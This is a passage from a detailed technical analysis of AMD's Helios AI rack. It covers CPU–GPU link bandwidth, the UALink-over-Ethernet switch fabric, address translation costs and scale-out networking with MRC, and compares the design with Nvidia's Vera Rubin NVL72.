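AMD has not said that the link uses PCIe circuits, but its white paper labels the link "64 Gb/s", and George Cozma of Chips and Cheese suggested to StorageReview that it runs over the CPU's PCIe lanes. AMD has used PCIe circuits for other kinds of links before. In two-processor servers with Genoa, an older EPYC generation, groups of 16 PCIe lanes serve as coherent links between the processors, at the same speed per lane as PCIe Gen 5, according to WikiChip. SemiAnalysis reports that the MI350 series used PCIe 5.0 circuits for its links to other GPUs and ran them at 1.2 times the normal speed.

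It is harder to tell whether the link takes lanes away from other devices. StorageReview calculates that four GPUs use 64 of the CPU's 128 lanes and leave 64 for drives and network cards. But AMD lists 128 lanes for the 9686F and only 96 for the 9996, and its white paper lists up to 96 PCIe lanes "plus" the Infinity Fabric interface. The link may therefore have its own connections that signal at the PCIe rate. Its bandwidth is the same either way, but a customer who wants the 256-core part should check how many lanes remain for other devices.

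The MI455X reads its own HBM 182 times as fast as it reads host memory over the link, and filling its 432 GB from host memory takes at least 3.4 seconds. Four GPUs reading from the host at full speed need 512 GB/s, half the memory bandwidth of the reference tray. If they also write at full speed, they need all of it, and the CPU has none left for its own work. With MRDIMMs, the CPU would have about 600 GB/s left.

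### One CPU for four GPUs, or one for two

Nvidia puts 36 of its Vera CPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72, one for every two GPUs. Vera has 88 Arm cores and up to 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. StorageReview gives the bandwidth between a Vera and its two GPUs as 1.8 TB/s. If the GPUs share it equally, each gets 900 GB/s in both directions combined, 3.5 times as much as an MI455X gets.

| For every four GPUs | Helios, reference | Helios, 256-core option | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
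|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPUs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CPU cores | 96 | 256 | 176 |
| Estimated CPU throughput | 0.65 | 1.1 | 1 |
| CPU memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s (1.6 with MRDIMMs) | 2.4 TB/s |
| CPU–GPU bandwidth, both directions | 1.0 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| CPU power rating | 500 W | 600 W | up to 900 W |

The throughput row is based on AMD's own estimates for SPECrate 2026, a benchmark that runs many copies of ordinary programs at once. StorageReview reports that AMD puts the 96-core Venice 1.2 times ahead of Vera per core. A Helios tray has one Venice where Nvidia has two Veras, so the comparison for four GPUs is

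(96 × 1.2) ÷ (2 × 88) = 0.65.

AMD claims that the 256-core Venice has 2.2 times the throughput of Nvidia's Vera, processor for processor. A Helios rack has half as many CPUs as Nvidia's, so with that part it would have about 1.1 times the CPU throughput. In January, a Helios rack appeared to have 45% more CPU cores than Nvidia's, but the reference rack has 45% fewer and, by AMD's estimates, about a third less CPU throughput.

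AMD told StorageReview that it chose the ratio of one CPU to four GPUs deliberately, mainly because a Venice core is faster than a Vera core. It added that one Venice can hold far more memory than a CPU using LPDDR and has enough memory bandwidth to fill the links to all four GPUs, and that customers who want more host computing power can install a larger model. AMD originally claimed a 10% lead per core, then raised it to 20% after Nvidia published results for Vera and AMD repeated the comparison with the same compiler. If AMD's figure assumes 5 GHz and the Helios part reaches only 4.8 GHz, the lead shrinks to about 15%.

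The argument is convincing for work that depends on a few fast threads, such as launching GPU programs. It is weaker for data preparation and agents' tools, which can use many cores at once. According to ITdaily, AMD says the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AI data centers has moved from one-to-four to one-to-one and is still rising. That ratio is consistent with the Helios design only if most of the additional CPUs are in other racks, so a customer who runs many agents has to budget for those too.

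### Which workloads would feel the difference

A model that fits in HBM makes little use of the host link. The GPUs exchange results over the scale-up network, and traffic to other racks also bypasses the CPU because the NICs connect directly to the GPUs. In Nvidia's rack, the NICs connect to the Vera CPU, according to SemiAnalysis as cited by StorageReview, so traffic to other racks shares the link between CPU and GPU. At full network speed, that traffic uses 200 GB/s of each Rubin GPU's 450 GB/s in each direction. The remaining 250 GB/s is still about twice the host-link bandwidth of an MI455X.

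Programs that keep part of a model in CPU memory depend much more on the link. AMD claims up to 1.8 times as many tokens per second with Venice as host. StorageReview traces this claim to a test in which a server streamed the weights of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, from CPU memory to a GPU. The PCIe Gen 5 link ran at 89–95% of its limit, while memory reads stayed below 10% of their limit. AMD projected the gain from PCIe Gen 6, which is twice as fast. The projection is reasonable for this kind of program, and by the same logic Vera's link would help even more. But the model's 16-bit weights take only 60 GB, so on Helios there would be no reason to keep them outside the GPU.

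Long conversations are a more realistic case. An operator can move a conversation's KV cache to CPU memory while the user is away and load it back later instead of recomputing it. Loading a 20 GB cache back takes at least 156 milliseconds on Helios and 44 milliseconds on Vera Rubin. But each MI455X has 144 GB more HBM than a Rubin GPU, so the operator has to move caches out less often.

Storage traffic on Helios has to cross the CPU because the drives connect to it and not to the GPUs. Nvidia's NICs have a built-in PCIe switch to which drives can connect directly, and StorageReview writes that a Rubin GPU can then read from them "without touching the CPU". This seems to conflict with StorageReview's description of the NICs as attached to Vera, Nvidia's CPU. The two statements can both be true if the data passes through the Vera chip but bypasses its cores and memory, which would still reduce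 delay and the use of CPU memory bandwidth somewhat.

The drives are probably a tighter limit than the Infinity Fabric links. If each of the five drives has four PCIe Gen 6 lanes, together they can transfer at most 160 GB/s, less than a third of the 512 GB/s that the four GPU links carry in each direction. During training, operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can restart after a failure. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at 14 bytes per parameter (the gradients are not needed) takes 14 TB, or 778 GB per tray. The GPUs can send that to host memory in 1.5 seconds, and it fits in the reference tray's 1 TB if other programs leave enough space. Writing it to the drives takes at least 4.9 seconds, but the GPUs can continue training in the meantime.

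AMD plans a faster link between host and GPU for the next generation. The host will be Verano, an EPYC processor with up to 72 cores and LPDDR memory, due in the second half of 2027. StorageReview reports that its links to GPUs will run at 112 Gb/s per lane. A 16-lane link would carry 224 GB/s in each direction, about half of what each Rubin GPU gets from Vera.

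## The network that joins the 72 GPUs inside the rack

The four GPUs in a compute tray have no direct links to one another. All traffic between GPUs, even those in the same tray, passes through one of 12 switches in the middle of the rack.

### How fast the exchange has to be

Mixture-of-experts models show how much data the GPUs exchange. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a published design, represents each token as 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight of 256 experts. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, a survey of 11 kinds of scale-up network, work through a case in which a GPU holds 512 tokens in a 16-bit format and all the chosen experts are on other GPUs. The GPU then has to send

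512 tokens × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 58.7 MB,

and the experts return about as much. If the two transfers together may take 0.5 to 1 millisecond, each GPU needs 117 to 235 GB/s in one direction.

An MI455X can send 1,800 GB/s over the scale-up network, so each transfer takes at least 33 microseconds. The same transfer would take 196 microseconds over the GPU's three NICs, at a combined 300 GB/s. Even the NICs would meet the requirement if tokens were spread evenly, but tokens rarely are. A GPU with a popular expert receives far more tokens than average, and the other GPUs have to wait for it.

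When a model generates an answer, delay matters more than bandwidth. Xu and colleagues consider Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, and assume two exchanges per layer, one after the other. If the model generates a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication can take up a tenth of that time, each of the 252 exchanges must finish within 4 to 10 microseconds. An MI455X can send the 32.8 KB of data for one token in 18 nanoseconds, so almost all of the exchange time goes to fixed delays, such as starting the transfer, passing through the switch and synchronizing the GPUs.

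### One read from another GPU's memory

When a program on GPU A loads a value from the memory of GPU B, in another tray, it uses a virtual address, just as it would for local memory. GPU A's memory management unit translates this address. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (Fatima, Ta and Beckmann, 2026) explains that in UALink the result is a "network physical address", which refers to a location outside the local server. Only GPU B can convert it into a position in its own HBM.

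GPU A then turns the load into a UALink read request with GPU B's identifier. UALink identifiers have 10 bits, enough for 1,024 processors. AMD's management software assigns them.

The request goes to one of the network adapters built into the GPU. ServeTheHome counts 18 of them, each running at 800 Gb/s. The adapter puts the request into an Ethernet frame, which consists of a header, the contents and a checksum. It can pack several requests into one frame. Waiting for more requests makes better use of the link but delays those that have already arrived, so the adapter adjusts the packing to balance bandwidth against delay.

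The frame's header contains the receiver's hardware address, or MAC address. UALoE does not use the IP addresses that guide traffic across larger networks, because every receiver is one switch away. An ordinary Ethernet switch learns which device is on which port by watching the traffic, but StorageReview reports that the switches in Helios use a fixed table of MAC addresses. The switch looks up GPU B in the table and forwards the frame to it.

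GPU B converts the network address into a physical one, reads its memory and sends the data back in another frame through a switch. The data arrives in a register on GPU A, and the wave that needed it can continue.

The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) sets a target of less than 1 microsecond from request to response, with cables shorter than 4 meters. Even this short delay makes it hard to use the full bandwidth with loads alone. To receive 1.8 TB/s with a delay of 1 microsecond, a GPU must have 1.8 MB of requested data in transit at all times. If each load fetches 4 bytes for each of the 32 threads in a wave, about 14,000 loads must be in progress. The GPU can hold only 16,384 waves, so nearly all of them would be waiting unless each issued several loads at once.

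Programs can instead move large blocks with direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy data while the compute units do other work. In the MI455X, AMD split these engines into front-end and back-end units. The front-end units accept a transfer from the program and divide it into pieces, and the back-end units, which sit next to the network links, send the pieces to the other GPU. StorageReview reports that the back-end units spread the work over all available links and avoid congested ones. AMD's communication libraries can therefore work without information about how the network is wired.

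### Flow control and retransmission

A frame can be lost because electrical noise corrupts it or because it reaches a switch or GPU that has no buffer space left. Ordinary Ethernet drops the frame either way and leaves recovery to software, which would take far too long for a memory read.

StorageReview reports that Helios uses priority flow control, a standard Ethernet function, to keep buffers from filling up. When a buffer is nearly full, the receiver signals the sender to pause one class of traffic. It has to signal early because frames already on their way still need space. A 400 Gb/s link delivers 50 bytes per nanosecond, so every 100 nanoseconds of reaction time takes up another 5 KB of buffer.

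Many newer scale-up networks, including native UALink, use credit-based flow control instead. The receiver grants credits for the buffer space it has, and the sender transmits only as much as its credits cover. Xu and colleagues write that this method uses buffers more fully and makes a frame for a busy receiver less likely to hold up frames for others. Broadcom (2026), which makes the switch chips in Helios, lists credit-based flow control beneath UALoE in a diagram of Ethernet technologies, but labels the diagram illustrative. StorageReview's account is specifically about Helios, so Helios more likely uses priority flow control.

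Link-layer retry replaces corrupted frames. The sender numbers its frames and keeps copies until the receiver confirms them. If a frame's checksum is wrong, the receiver asks for the frame again. Opsasnick, of Broadcom, points out that this is faster than resending a frame over the whole route but does not prevent losses from full buffers, so a network also needs flow control.

ServeTheHome reports that UALoE can recover a lost frame either on the link or by having the original GPU resend it. Resending from the GPU also helps when a link or switch fails and traffic has to take another route. According to Xu and colleagues, native UALink detects errors between the two end points but does not retransmit between them.

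### Twelve switches and 2,592 links

Each MI455X has 36 links to the scale-up network. A link consists of two lanes of 200 Gb/s and carries 400 Gb/s in each direction. Three links go to each of the 12 switches:

12 switches × 3 links = 36 links per GPU

72 GPUs × 3 links = 216 links per switch

72 × 36 = 12 × 216 = 2,592 links in the rack.

The switches are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chips, two in each of the six switch trays. They are standard products that data centers also use in their ordinary networks. The switches have no links to one another because each one connects to all 72 GPUs.

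The bandwidth follows from the number of links:

36 × 400 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,800 GB/s, or 1.8 TB/s, in each direction

1.8 TB/s × 2 = 3.6 TB/s per GPU, both directions counted

3.6 TB/s × 72 = 259.2 TB/s per rack, which AMD rounds to 260.

The rack total counts every byte twice, once when it leaves a GPU and once when it arrives at another, so the GPUs can pass at most about 130 TB of data to one another per second. Both figures are peak rates, and frame headers take up part of them.

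A GPU that only reads from other GPUs receives at most 1.8 TB/s, about a thirteenth of the bandwidth of its own HBM.

The MI355X used no switches. In a server of eight GPUs, each had a 153 GB/s link to each of the other seven. The same arrangement with 72 GPUs would need 71 links per GPU. If those links shared 1.8 TB/s, each pair of GPUs would have only 25 GB/s, even when the rest of the network was idle. Two GPUs connected through switches can use the full 1.8 TB/s. AMD's other reasons for using switches are that all routes are equally fast, which makes work easier to schedule, and that all have the same protection against faults.

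The rack needs 12 switches because of the chip AMD had to use, the Tomahawk 6. Each chip has 512 lanes, enough for seven per GPU, but a GPU's 72 lanes do not divide evenly by seven, so AMD connects six to each switch. Shan and colleagues note that this leaves 80 lanes of every switch unused, about 16% of its capacity. They expect UALink switches with 115.2 Tb/s, compared with 102.4 Tb/s for the Tomahawk 6. A switch of that size could take eight lanes from every GPU, so the rack would need only nine switches.

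### Why AMD used Ethernet switches

AMD helped create UALink, but no UALink switch was ready when AMD designed Helios. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI* reported in 2025 that AMD would use the Tomahawk 6 because the UALink switches from Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. At CES in January 2026, Tom's Hardware still considered native UALink possible if suppliers delivered in the second half of the year. Later that year, all the Helios systems shown at the Computex trade show in Taipei used UALink over Ethernet (UALoE), according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026). The article predicts that versions with native UALink will follow, but that AMD's next generation of racks will replace them in less than a year.

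AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) presents Ethernet as an advantage in itself because it is a mature technology that the industry already knows, unlike a proprietary network such as Nvidia's NVLink. Customers can use familiar switches and management tools. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) reports that AMD made this argument central to the launch, but that important performance figures for its networks came from simulations.

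Shan and colleagues write that Broadcom was AMD's only option for the switch chip, because no other company sold one of about 100 Tb/s with 200 Gb/s lanes. AMD therefore depends on Broadcom's schedule and has to work with Broadcom on problems that Nvidia can solve internally. Meta's version of the rack will use six 51.2 Tb/s Ethernet switches, which together have a quarter of the reference design's switching capacity.

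### How UALink and ESUN fit together

UALink defines memory operations between processors (reads, writes and atomic operations) and how to pack them for transmission. Native UALink uses Ethernet's electrical signaling but sends data in fixed 640-byte units instead of Ethernet frames. An Ethernet switch cannot forward these units.

ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) is an Open Compute Project standard for the network layers below the memory operations. According to Synopsys' *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI*, it covers headers, forwarding and lossless delivery across equipment from different makers. ESUN does not define memory operations, but UALoE runs those of UALink over Ethernet, so the two standards complement each other in Helios.

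Broadcom also developed its own method for carrying memory operations, Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE). APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025) reported that Broadcom planned to standardize SUE through the Open Compute Project. SUE's successor, SUE-T, serves the same purpose as UALoE.

| Standard | Published by | What it defines | Role in Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| UALink 200G 1.0 | UALink Consortium, April 2025 | memory operations, data units and links | supplies the memory operations |
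| ESUN 1.0 | Open Compute Project, March 2026 | Ethernet headers, forwarding and lossless delivery | Ethernet layer beneath UALoE |
| SUE-T 1.0 | Open Compute Project, October 2026 | memory operations over Ethernet | none; an alternative to UALoE |

The dates come from Xu and colleagues. AMD contributed to ESUN, and ServeTheHome and StorageReview describe UALoE as building on it. But StorageReview describes forwarding by MAC address, which also works with ordinary Ethernet frames, so it is unclear how much of the new standard the first racks use.

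AMD's documents can be confusing on this point. The launch article on its ROCm software blog mentions ESUN in connection with traffic between racks, and the white paper's conclusion swaps the terms "scale-up" and "scale-out".

Open standards do not yet let customers mix GPUs from different makers in one rack. AMD writes that the UALoE links use its own Infinity Fabric protocol, parts of which it contributed to UALink. ServeTheHome notes that UALink could in principle allow such mixing, but that nobody has done it.

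### The objection to Ethernet

Tom's Hardware warns that Ethernet, designed for general networking, may add delay and overhead and make the timing of transfers less predictable. If so, GPUs would spend more time waiting, even though Helios matches Nvidia's rack in bandwidth on paper. In Converge Digest's *Hot Interconnects UALink for Rack-Scale AI Interconnects*, Sharada Yeluri of Astera Labs makes a similar case for native UALink. Astera Labs is developing UALink switches, so it would benefit from UALink's adoption.

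The complaint about overhead is the weakest part of the objection, because calculations by Xu and colleagues give no reason to think that Ethernet wastes more bandwidth than native UALink. To send 256 bytes of data, an Ethernet frame with an ESUN header needs at least 278 bytes, so up to 92% of the frame is useful data. Native UALink needs a full 640-byte unit, of which only 40% is useful if nothing else shares it. UALink can fill the rest of the unit with other requests, and UALoE adds some information of its own to the Ethernet frame, so the difference may disappear or reverse under heavy traffic.

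Delay is a more serious concern, because a conventional switch reads a frame's header, looks up the address, stores the frame and schedules it before sending it on. Xu and colleagues say that bringing the delay of an Ethernet-compatible network close to that of a small dedicated switch is an unsolved problem.

AMD replies that the network is simple. Every frame passes through exactly one switch, and the adapters in the GPU only handle memory operations over short links, so they need much less control logic and buffering than a full NIC. StorageReview goes further and describes each GPU as one "fixed-latency hop" from every other, but the latency can only be fixed while traffic is light. If 71 GPUs each send 1 MB to the same GPU, the data takes at least 39 microseconds to arrive over that GPU's links, and frames have to wait. In both AMD's network and Nvidia's, the single layer of switches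 prevents congestion between switches but not at the receiver.

AMD has published a measured bandwidth for the scale-up network but no measured latency. The closest available figure is the 300 nanoseconds that Fatima and colleagues assumed for a UALink switch in a simulation. A read passes through a switch twice, so switching would take 600 nanoseconds, more than half of UALink's 1-microsecond target. Nobody outside AMD and its customers can say yet how the Tomahawk 6 compares, but if it took 200 nanoseconds longer per pass, a read would take 400 nanoseconds longer. That would be a noticeable but not decisive 4–10% of the time available for one exchange in the Llama example.

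Nvidia's switches can also do arithmetic, which helps when GPUs split one multiplication among them (tensor parallelism) and have to add up the parts. In Helios, the GPUs add the parts themselves. With a common method, each of *n* GPUs sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the result. If the switch adds the parts and distributes the sum, each GPU sends its data only once.

Xu and colleagues give the example of eight GPUs processing an 8,192-token prompt with Llama 3.1 405B. The summed result is 268 MB, and each GPU sends 470 MB. This takes at least 0.26 milliseconds at 1.8 TB/s, compared with 0.15 milliseconds if the switch does the adding. The benefit is smaller and less certain for mixture-of-experts routing, because each token goes to different experts and there is little to add on the way to them.

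AMD does not list arithmetic in the switches as a function of Helios, and ESUN does not define it. It is possible with Ethernet, since ETH+, a Chinese standard based on Ethernet, includes computing in the network. The UALink Consortium added optional arithmetic in switches to UALink in April 2026, so a later Helios with native UALink switches could have it. However, a switch must decrypt data before adding it, so customers who encrypt their traffic would have to trust the switches too.

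### The cost of translating addresses

GPU B has to translate the network address of every request it receives, and this takes time with any kind of switch. Fatima and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD Research, simulated the effect in groups of 8 to 64 GPUs connected by native UALink. In each simulation, all GPUs sent data to all others at once, as they do when running mixture-of-experts models.

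The simulated GPU keeps recent address translations in small tables. Each group of four lanes has a table with 32 entries, and all the groups share a larger one with 512. Each entry covers a 2 MB page, so the larger table covers about 1 GB of memory, a small part of the MI455X's 432 GB. If neither table has the translation, the GPU searches up to five levels of page tables in memory.

Exchanges of 1 MB took up to 1.4 times as long as they would have with instant translation. In a group of 16 GPUs, translation accounted for up to 30% of the time between request and response. Exchanges of 16 MB took only about 1.1 times as long, because many requests used the same pages and only the first request for each page had to wait for a search. Larger tables helped little once they could hold all the pages in use.

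The small exchanges matter for inference. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, a GPU sends 1 MB when it has only about nine tokens to route. Fatima and colleagues suggest loading the translations before the data arrives, while the GPUs are still calculating.

The simulation took its table sizes and delays from earlier research, not from the MI455X. Its GPUs also start with empty tables, whereas a server that uses the same memory for every token may keep its translations. The slowdown in Helios could therefore be much smaller. NVLink requires the same translation, so the slowdown is not an argument against AMD's choice of Ethernet.

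### Comparison with Nvidia's 36 switches

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 reaches the same bandwidth with three times as many switch chips. Nvidia designed the NVSwitch 6 for a rack of 72 GPUs, and each chip has one 400 Gb/s connection per GPU.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | 12 Tomahawk 6 | 36 NVSwitch 6 |
| Switch trays | 6 | 9 |
| Capacity per chip, each direction | 102.4 Tb/s | 28.8 Tb/s |
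| Capacity in use | 86.4 Tb/s | 28.8 Tb/s |
| Bandwidth from one GPU to one switch, each direction | 1.2 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth per rack, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s |

AMD argues that using fewer, larger switches leaves fewer parts that can fail, though each failure then removes more bandwidth. Besides the switch chips, Helios needs retimers, chips that receive a weakened signal and send out a clean copy. Shan and colleagues report that a rack needs more than 550 of them, for up to 85% of its scale-up links. Nvidia's copper connections don't need retimers.

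Shan and colleagues attribute this to weak signaling circuits in the MI455X, possibly because AMD designed the same circuits to support several kinds of link. AMD says the retimers provide a margin for differences in manufacturing, temperature and aging. Both explanations can be true. The retimers add cost, power consumption and some delay, and technicians have to tune them when they set up a rack.

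### HPE's version with a Juniper switch

Customers can also buy Helios with a different switch. Juniper, a network equipment maker owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), worked with Broadcom on a scale-up switch for the rack. Converge Digest's *AMD and HPE Team on Open Rack-Scale Helios Architecture* says the switch was built specifically for Helios and UALoE, and Lockwood calls it a competitor to NVSwitch.

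EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* gives a bandwidth of 260 TB/s for HPE's rack, the same as for AMD's reference design. Since Shan and colleagues found no alternative to the Tomahawk 6 at this speed, HPE's switch probably uses the same chip in a different tray, with different software. It would then have the same strengths and weaknesses as the reference design in delay and in-network arithmetic.

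On 2 December 2026, EconoTimes still described the switch as part of a planned configuration. The cloud provider Vultr placed HPE's first order for Helios, which is worth $1.2 billion and includes networking equipment. HPE has not said when it will ship the racks.

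## The networks that leave the rack

Each compute tray connects to two networks outside the rack. Up to 12 Vulcano NICs link its four GPUs to the scale-out network, and one Salina DPU links its host CPU to the front-end network. Both chips belong to Pensando, AMD's line of programmable network chips.

A full rack can send 21.6 TB/s over the scale-out network, compared with 0.9 TB/s over the front-end network. GPUs working on the same job use the scale-out network to exchange large blocks of data at the same time, and one late block can hold up all of them. Front-end traffic comes from many sources and needs security checks.

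*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm et al., 2025) notes that one physical network could do both jobs, but *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) gives a practical reason to use separate networks. In the OpenAI and Microsoft training clusters it describes, the NICs spread every transfer evenly over several parallel networks. Ordinary traffic stays on a single path, so if it shared these networks, it would slow one of them, and that one would then limit every transfer.

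### A message from one rack to another

A GPU can load a value directly from another tray in its rack, but not from another rack. Programs instead use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which NICs copy blocks of data between the memories of two machines. The host CPU registers the memory areas and sets up a connection between the two NICs, but the data does not pass through the CPU.

For each transfer, software sends the Vulcano NIC a request with the block's address, length and destination. The NIC reads the block from the GPU's HBM over UALink, which StorageReview describes as just a private wire in this role, and splits it into packets. With MRC, one of the protocols Vulcano supports, every packet includes the address where its contents belong in the receiving GPU's memory. The packets then cross the switches between the racks. The receiving Vulcano writes each packet straight into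 HBM as it arrives, even if the packets are out of order, and reports the message as complete once it has them all.

Sending data between racks takes longer than a memory operation inside one. With Nvidia's ConnectX-8 NICs, Araujo and colleagues measured one-way delays of 5.1 microseconds through one switch and 6.5 microseconds through three. Vulcano's delays may differ, but UALink's target inside the rack is less than 1 microsecond for a request and its response together.

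### Why three NICs fit on each GPU

An 800 Gb/s NIC needs a somewhat faster connection to its GPU, because packet headers take up part of the bandwidth. The MI455X can provide it in two ways:

PCIe Gen 6: 16 lanes × 64 Gb/s = 1,024 Gb/s

UALink: 8 lanes × 128 Gb/s = 1,024 Gb/s

UALink runs each lane twice as fast as PCIe, so a NIC needs only half as many lanes. According to ServeTheHome, the I/O die supports either two 16-lane PCIe connections or three eight-lane UALink connections. There are enough lanes for a fourth NIC over UALink, but AMD supports only three.

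Helios normally has all three, which gives

3 NICs × 800 Gb/s = 2,400 Gb/s per GPU in each direction

2,400 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 300 GB/s in each direction

300 GB/s × 2 = 600 GB/s per GPU, both directions counted

600 GB/s × 72 = 43.2 TB/s per rack, which AMD rounds to 43.

This is six times the scale-out bandwidth of the MI355X, which had one 400 Gb/s NIC. At the launch, AMD (2026) claimed 50% more than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, whose GPUs have 1,600 Gb/s each. That advantage depends on the third NIC, since a Helios rack with two NICs per GPU has 28.8 TB/s, the same as Nvidia's. A customer who prefers another maker's NICs will probably have to connect them over PCIe and give up the third NIC.

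### What has to stay inside the rack

Moving 1 GB out of a GPU takes at least

1 GB ÷ 1,800 GB/s = 0.56 milliseconds over the scale-up network

1 GB ÷ 300 GB/s = 3.3 milliseconds over the scale-out network.

The scale-out network is six times slower than the one inside the rack even at its peak rate, and AMD has so far measured only 190 GB/s. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest exchanges, the partial sums and expert traffic of every layer, inside the rack. The fixed delay of a single trip between racks could also use up most of the 4 to 10 microseconds available for one exchange in the Llama example.

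Training across racks is easier because the racks can work on different examples and combine their gradients only once per training step. For a trillion-parameter model, 16-bit gradients take up 2 TB, or 27.8 GB for each of the 72 GPUs in a rack. The common method of summing gradients across many racks requires each GPU to send almost twice that amount, about 56 GB. Sending it takes each GPU at least 185 milliseconds with three NICs, or 278 with two. Part of the transfer can happen while the GPUs are still calculating.

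### Where ordinary Ethernet falls short

Most AI clusters that use Ethernet run RDMA over it with a protocol called RoCE. RoCE's transport rules come almost unchanged from InfiniBand, a network designed more than 25 years ago, when computing power was expensive. The rules assume that the network delivers packets in order and loses none.

To keep packets in order, switches send all the packets of a connection along the same path. They choose the path with a hash function, a formula that turns the connection's addresses into a seemingly random number. Two connections can therefore end up on the same link while other links are idle. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that in a small network of 64 endpoints, two connections have a 25% chance of sharing a path if there are four to choose from, and a 6.25% chance if there are 16. Two connections that share a path each get half the bandwidth, possibly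 for as long as the job runs.

RoCE usually avoids packet loss with priority flow control, the pause signals that Helios also uses inside the rack. In a network with several layers of switches, a paused switch fills up and has to pause the switches before it, so the congestion spreads to traffic going elsewhere. Araujo and colleagues had seven machines send to one machine and watched an unrelated connection to that machine's neighbor. Under RoCE, that connection lost about 25% of its bandwidth, even with additional congestion control.

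If a RoCE network loses a packet, the sender resends that packet and everything after it. When a link fails, the sender has to wait until the switches find a new route or a timer runs out.

### Ultra Ethernet and MRC

AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel, Microsoft and others set out to replace RoCE with a new protocol, Ultra Ethernet, which runs on existing Ethernet switches. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published the current version, 1.0.2, in January 2026. The main change from RoCE is packet spraying, in which the sender spreads the packets of one message over many paths. Hash collisions still happen, but they last only a packet or so, and the switches' buffers can absorb them.

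MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection) borrows many of these ideas but keeps RoCE's programming model. OpenAI developed it with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and released it through the Open Compute Project in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, 2026). *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) argues that a completely new protocol needs new hardware, new software and years of work before products from different makers can interoperate. MRC is narrower and can only write to remote memory, which is enough for the AI training jobs it was made for.

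An MRC connection typically uses 128 to 256 paths. The sender puts an entropy value in each packet, a number the switches use to select the packet's path. The receiver's acknowledgments list which packets have arrived, so the sender repeats only the missing ones. Switches with growing queues mark the packets passing through. The receiver returns the mark with the entropy value, and the sender avoids that path for a while.

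If a packet is lost, the sender immediately stops using that packet's path and sends test packets until the path works again. Araujo and colleagues write that MRC gets around a failed path within a few tens of microseconds. An overloaded switch can also cut off a packet's contents and forward just the header, which lets the receiver request the packet again without waiting for a timer. Because MRC recovers from losses quickly, it does not need pause signals. In the test with seven senders, the unrelated connection kept its full speed.

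Araujo and colleagues also compared the two protocols on 64 AMD GPUs with Pollara NICs, Vulcano's 400 Gb/s predecessor. In a ring all-reduce, where each GPU passes partial sums to the next, RoCE with one connection generally reached half the possible throughput. Using 16 connections helped, but a single MRC connection was still faster. When the researchers made the NICs drop 0.1% of packets, MRC lost little speed on large messages. At 1%, MRC fell to about a third of the intended throughput and RoCE was practically unusable. The gap between the protocols was smaller when every GPU sent to every other, because the many connections already spread the load evenly.

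MRC's own designers ran these tests, using 64 GPUs, fewer than one Helios rack has. OpenAI's use of MRC to train its models on tens of thousands of GPUs is stronger evidence, but those clusters use Nvidia NICs. Araujo and colleagues list Vulcano among the NICs that can run MRC but give no results for it.

### Large clusters with two layers of switches

MRC also makes it practical to split each NIC's port into several slower ones and connect each to its own parallel network, or plane. A switch has more ports if each is slower, so the network needs fewer layers. Araujo and colleagues calculate that 51.2 Tb/s switches can connect about 65,000 NICs in three layers at 800 Gb/s, or 131,000 in two layers with eight planes of 100 Gb/s.

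The Vulcano boards in Helios can split each NIC into four ports of 200 Gb/s, according to AMD's *Scaling Out Future-Ready AI Infrastructure*. A Tomahawk 6 switch has 512 ports at that speed. In each plane, 512 lower switches can each connect 256 NICs and use their other 256 ports for the upper layer:

512 × 256 = 131,072 NICs.

A Helios rack has 216 NICs, so two layers are enough for about 600 racks, or 43,700 GPUs.

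Planes do not protect against every fault. Araujo and colleagues report that connections fail if a NIC's optical transceiver drops out, because all of the NIC's planes run through it. In Helios, a board with six NICs has three transceivers, each serving two NICs.

### How Vulcano runs several protocols

Many NICs have the protocol fixed in their circuits, but engineers program Vulcano in P4, a language for describing how a chip processes packets. AMD (2025) showed the internal design of the older Pollara in a conference presentation. A parser picks out the fields of a packet's header, and the packet then goes through a row of stages. Each stage has a unit that looks up entries in a table, and four small processors that act on those entries. A final unit writes the contents to memory.

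To support a new protocol, AMD changes the programs in these stages and the layout of the tables. MRC requires choosing an entropy value for each packet, tracking which packets have arrived and storing the condition of each path. AMD's *From Innovation to Deployment Ready* (2026) says that AMD put an improved version of RoCE on Pollara before the MRC specification existed, and that this version later evolved into MRC. AMD could therefore run MRC on Pollara, a 400 Gb/s NIC it had designed earlier, and then moved it to Vulcano.

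Operators can also choose where the spraying happens. Vulcano can vary the entropy values and let the switches' hash function choose the path, or it can specify the exact route itself. It can also let the switches do the spraying and only restore message order at the end. StorageReview counts MRC among the transports that comply with Ultra Ethernet, but MRC is a separate specification, and the NICs at both ends have to use the same transport.

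### AMD's simulation of the third NIC

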